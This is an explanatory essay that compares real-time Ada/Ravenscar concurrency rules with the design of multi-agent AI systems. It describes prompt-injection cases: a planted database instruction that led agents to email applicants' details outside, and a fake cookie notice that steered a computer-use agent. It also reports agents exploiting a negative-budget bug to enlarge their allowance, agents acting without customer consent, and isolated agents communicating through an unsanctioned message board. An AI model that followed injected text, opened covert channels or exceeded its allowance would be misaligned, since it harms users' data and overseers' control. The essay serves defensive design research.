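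Ravenscar-Java restricts Java's real-time extensions to a smaller set of classes, with a few additions. According to *Safety-Critical Java* (2018), Ravenscar-Java programs are still valid real-time Java but follow extra rules based on Ravenscar. These rules are meant to make timing and memory use predictable, so that engineers can analyse a program in advance. An ordinary Java compiler doesn't check them, so a separate tool has to. Models' training data contains plenty of Java, but little of it follows this profile.

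RTIC is a Rust framework for real-time programs. Its tasks run in response to interrupts or requests from other parts of the program. Its documentation, *Real-Time Interrupt-driven Concurrency*, lists as guarantees that tasks share memory without data races and that the compiler ensures they cannot deadlock. RTIC uses Baker's stack resource policy, which is closely related to Ada's ceiling locking. It calculates the ceilings from the tasks that use each resource, so a model writing the code cannot enter a wrong one like that in the guide's example program.

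As with ceiling locking, the deadlock guarantee covers only shared resources, and RTIC does not prove that every deadline will be met. An engineer also needs a limit on how often a program starts tasks, because it can start them on request. RTIC has an advantage for AI-written code because models are probably better at writing Rust than Ada, but Ada code can be checked with SPARK's proofs and the established method for analysing Ravenscar tasks.

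### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published test of language models on Ravenscar or Jorvik code. Philipp's work comes closest, but it covers sequential programs. A useful experiment would give the same model the same specifications under four conditions:

| Language | Feedback to the model |
|---|---|
| Full Ada | Compiler and ordinary tests |
| Ravenscar | Compiler and ordinary tests |
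| Ravenscar | The complete checking sequence |
| Jorvik | The complete checking sequence |

Comparing full Ada with Ravenscar under the same feedback would show the effect of the restrictions, and comparing the two Ravenscar conditions would show the effect of the additional checks. Each condition should have the same amount of model use, since more attempts alone can raise the pass rate considerably.

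The specifications should describe small control programs, with deadlines and event rates that the model cannot change. Some programs should need a buffer, a wait with a time limit or a group of tasks that start together, because these requirements lead to workarounds. People who haven't seen the programs should write the final tests. The tests should run the programs on a real board, try to provoke the longest delays, and use a model checker to look for lost items and tasks that wait forever.

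The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 10% of accepted programs contained a serious fault in one condition and 5% in the other, researchers would need about 430 accepted programs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if many of the programs came from the same specification.

The researchers should report the number of specifications completed and the share of accepted programs with faults, because a checker that rejected almost every program could have a very low fault rate and still be useless. Ravenscar's restrictions would be worthwhile if the model completed nearly as many specifications under them as in full Ada and the accepted programs had clearly fewer faults. If races and missed deadlines disappeared but lost messages became as common as those faults had been, the workarounds would have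 cancelled much of the benefit.

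## Multi-step AI agent programs and what carries over to them

An AI agent works in a loop. A language model chooses an action, such as reading a file or sending an email, a program carries it out through a tool, and the model receives the result before choosing again. Several agents running at once behave much like concurrent tasks, whatever language their code is written in. They can wait for one another, overwrite shared data and finish too late.

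### Ravenscar's rules for agents

Suppose a railway's control office uses three agents. A assesses fault reports from drivers, B updates the timetable, and C writes maintenance plans. Their designers could adopt rules like Ravenscar's:

| Rule for Ravenscar tasks | Rule for agents | What follows | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks cannot create tasks | A fixed list of agents, none of which can start another | The number of model requests in progress has a limit | Each agent makes one request at a time, and no tool can start an agent indirectly |
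| Tasks share data through declared objects | Agents exchange messages only through declared channels | Engineers can list which agents can affect which | The system blocks every other route |
| An entry has at most one waiting caller | Every message queue has a maximum length | Memory use and time in the queue have limits | The receiver handles each message within a known time |
| Each task has one kind of release event (a convention) | Each agent has one trigger, with a minimum gap | A timing calculation can use one request rate per agent | Code outside the model enforces the gap |
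| Tasks cannot wait inside a protected operation | Agents cannot call a model while holding a lock | Other agents wait only for a short tool call | Every tool call has a time limit |

This translation is an inference from Ravenscar's rules. Researchers have built and tested parts of it, but no published agent system appears to follow all of it.

If A could start a helper for each fault report, a storm that damaged many trains would cause the same trouble as the unlimited reporters in the original `Train` program. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to limit requests. A model service needs memory for each request in progress, and once the expected work exceeds the available memory, delays grow without bound under any scheduling method.

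A less strict option lets agents start helpers but makes them share a budget. In *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), an agent that hands over work also gives up part of its allowance of tool calls and tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. This caps the total work, although the helpers could still send all their requests at once and delay everyone else. The cap also depends on the checking code being correct. An early version of the software accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by handing work over.

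### Fixing the plan in advance

Some security designs go further than Ravenscar and fix an agent's actions before it reads any outside material. This is meant to stop prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions to the model that did not come from its user.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern called plan-then-execute, in which the model lists its tool calls before making any of them. If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry cannot add another step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

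In CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, the model writes its plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, processes outside text that the planning model never sees. The program must use a restricted form of Python that excludes arbitrary `while` loops. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that this restriction makes it possible to turn the plan into a finite set of states and model-check it before any tool runs. For example, their checker can confirm that a plan to disconnect a computer from the network includes a request for approval first. It covers 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies they tried to reproduce. The other six depend on facts that are unknown before the plan runs, such as who can read a file at that moment.

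The checker assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so passing the check does not limit how long the plan takes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises the restricted Python as too permissive, partly because it keeps exceptions and lets variables change type. The paper recommends a purpose-built language.

A fixed plan makes agents less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how many harmless tasks agents completed with and without CaMeL:

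| Source | Models | Loss in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoDojo* | GPT-4o-mini | 40.4 |
| *AutoDojo* | GPT-5.4-mini | 24.6 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Average of five models | 21.6 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Average of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 13.4 |

The two sources used different tasks, but stronger models lost less in both. A CaMeL planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, which is probably easier for a stronger model.

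The loss is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice. The plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for text-based tasks, and about half of each plan went unused. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without restrictions, it completed 31 with a fixed plan on the first attempt, and 62 counting the best of five attempts.

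A newer design in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 for the design by Foerster and colleagues. Part of the gain may come from access to ready-made tools. In *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs* (2026), the success rate of an agent with a static plan fell almost to zero when the plan's assumptions were wrong, although the agent gave up sooner than more flexible ones.

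Ravenscar itself does not require this much, since each task can still choose what to do next. Designers could likewise fix the agents and channels and let each model choose its own actions. Presumably, the agents would then be more useful and designers could still calculate waiting times, but an injected instruction could change what an agent does.

### What passes between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that several CaMeL agents can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone. In one test, the researchers planted an instruction in a database, and a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. A database agent fetched the records and a coordinator had them summarised. The coordinator then copied the planted instruction, along with the summary, into its request to a notification agent. That agent sent the message to the colleague but also emailed the applicants'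 details to an outside address, because the planted text looked like part of its user's instructions.

Their solution gives each connection one channel for instructions and another for data. An interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and never with the divided channels. Dividing the channels lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points. For security, designers therefore have to specify which messages may contain instructions, as well as who may send messages to whom.

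The order of messages matters too. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026), a developer writes one workflow for all the agents, and a tool called ZipperGen derives each agent's program from it. In the paper's example, a planner decides whether a person should review a plan, and an orchestrator later combines the review with the result. If the orchestrator took messages as they arrived, the result could come before the review, and the workflow could get stuck. ZipperGen makes the planner notify the orchestrator whether to expect a review, so the orchestrator can wait for the messages in the right order.

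Bollig and colleagues proved that the derived programs cannot deadlock, and the proof assistant Lean checked every step. Ravenscar does not guarantee this, since it accepts the station program whose two tasks wait forever for each other's signals. However, ZipperGen's message queues have no maximum length, and Bollig and colleagues leave for future work the case where a model call never returns. An engineer therefore cannot use the proof to calculate the longest possible wait. *Lean4Agent* (2026) also uses Lean to check the structure of a workflow, independently of what the model does.

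Sikaroudi restricts which tools an agent can use at each stage of a conversation. For example, an airline agent can't use the tools that change bookings until the customer has said yes. When simulated customers told the agent to "just do it and stop asking", an ordinary agent using Claude Haiku 5.5 made changes without a clear yes in 29 of 128 runs, whereas the restricted agent never did. The restricted agent completed 105 runs and the ordinary one 112, a difference that could be due to chance.

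The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same keyword test both unlocked the tools and judged the result. A customer's reply of "yes, but not that one" would have passed the test. The software also rejects any set of rules with a stage from which the agent could never finish, so a permitted way to finish always exists, though the model might not take it.

### Deadlock among agents

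*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers, a classic deadlock problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat.

When the agents acted simultaneously and could not talk, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

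| Condition | Deadlock rate |
|---|---|
| Original test | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% |
| A rule that tells each agent which fork to take first | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

Newer models may do better. The test also used a loose definition of deadlock, counting a run as deadlocked once every fork was taken and no agent held two, even though an agent could still have put its fork down. Each zero comes from only 20 runs and is consistent with a true rate as high as 16%.

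The rule about forks was also only in the prompt, so the models could have ignored it. Judging by Ravenscar, it would be safer if the tool that hands out forks refused any request that breaks the order.

In practice, agents often don't know in advance which resources they will need. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on ten workloads in which they competed for shared data. Under a standard database method, each agent locked whatever it read or changed and kept the locks until its task was done. Trials averaged 0.81 deadlocks, and the agents finished only 4% faster than if they had worked one at a time. Agents held locks for minutes while their models worked. The system also couldn't break a deadlock by stopping an agent and undoing its work, because some of the agent's changes had already taken effect in the outside world.

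The last rule in the table of rules for agents is based on Ravenscar's ban on waiting inside protected operations. Each tool call would take one lock, read or change the data, and release the lock before the model continued. Like a ban on nested protected calls, the rule would prevent deadlock over locks, but the data could change while a model was working. *Position* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, warns that long model calls make it more likely that agents act on outdated information or overwrite one another's changes.

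Lyu and colleagues give an example from a computer cluster:

| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 4.5 | The repair agent lists the services and finds three with a faulty version |
| 4.5 | The release agent reads the version of one of those services |
| 6.1 | The release agent creates a test copy with the same faulty version |
| 8.2 | The repair agent fixes the three services on its list |

Both agents report success, but the test copy is still faulty. They never changed the same service, so giving each agent its own services to change would not have helped.

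A tool could refuse a change based on out-of-date information. At 6.1 seconds this check would let the release agent continue, since nothing the agent had read had changed. At 8.2 seconds it would stop the repair agent, but only if the check covered the whole list of services, not just the three the agent was about to fix. The agent would then read the list again and find the copy.

Lyu and colleagues instead notify an agent when something it has read changes, and let its model decide what to redo. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, and almost as reliable. But the method depends on the model's judgement, and in 5% of trials an inexpensive model misjudged whether a notification mattered.

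### Three agents and one model service

Much the same timing analysis works for the railway's agents as for Ravenscar tasks. Suppose all three agents use one model service, which finishes each request before starting the next. If several requests are waiting, the service takes A's first, then B's, then C's. It stops any request that reaches its cut-off.

| Agent | Minimum gap between requests (s) | Cut-off (s) | Deadline (s) |
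|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 120 | 20 | 120 |
| C | 300 | 60 | 300 |

These figures are invented, and applying the response-time method to them is an inference. The idea has some precedent, since *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners* (2026) cites a paper by Marref, Tarmissi and Chaibi on deadlines for language models "via response-time theory".

The service is busy at most 53% of the time, yet A can miss its deadline. If C's request starts just before A's arrives, A waits 60 seconds and finishes at 70 seconds. A higher-priority task is blocked in the same way when it has to wait for a low-priority task inside a protected object.

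Now suppose C splits its work into four requests of at most 15 seconds and sends each one when the previous one finishes. The longest request that can block A is then B's, at 20 seconds, so A finishes within 20 + 10 = 30 seconds.

| Agent | Longest response with C's work in one request (s) | Longest response with C's work in four requests (s) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70, too late | 30 |
| B | 100 | 45 |
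| C | 90 | 100 |

C takes longer because a new request from A can now go ahead of C's later pieces. A has no time to spare, so even a one-second network delay would make it late. Splitting C into smaller pieces would not help A, because B's request would still take 20 seconds. Splitting B's request into two 10-second pieces would reduce A's longest response time to 25 seconds.

The order in which the service takes requests also matters. If it took them in order of arrival, A could wait for both a piece of C's work and B's request, and would then finish at 45 seconds.

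The model may have to reread the earlier text at the start of each piece. That time counts towards the 15 seconds, so C might need five pieces instead of four. *EdgePace* (2026) describes a scheduler that pauses a model partway through its computation, for example between layers of the network, so that more urgent work can meet its deadlines.

Many real services also process requests in batches, so a request may take longer when the service is busy, much as tasks on different processors slow one another by competing for shared memory. The cut-offs would have to allow for the largest batch.

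### Where the comparison fails

An engineer can often find an upper bound for the execution time of an Ada task by analysing its code. A model call has no natural bound, because the model may keep generating text, so the agent system has to impose a cut-off. Ravenscar excludes the features an Ada programmer would use for this, `abort` and execution-time timers.

The service itself has to enforce the cut-off. If A merely stopped waiting after 10 seconds, the service might keep working on the abandoned request and delay the next one.

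A token limit is closer to Ravenscar's approach, because it works like a limit on a loop. At 50 tokens per second, for instance, a model limited to 500 tokens finishes writing within 10 seconds. But the speed still has to be measured. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) describes a driving assistant whose developers ran each model 300 times and used the longest time as its deadline. This was 186 milliseconds for the smallest model and 613 for the largest, though a later call could take longer.

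A request that reaches its cut-off may also return no usable answer. A then needs a fallback, such as passing the fault report to a person. An automatic retry would break the 60-second minimum gap, so the calculated response times would no longer hold.

Communication channels between agents are harder to control than those between Ada tasks. SPARK can find every variable that two tasks share, but agents with access to files or a network can leave messages almost anywhere. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Declaring the permitted channels therefore achieves little unless the surrounding system blocks all others.

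An agent, like AI-written code, can meet every deadline and still do harm. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. Their agent's plan included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website while following its plan.
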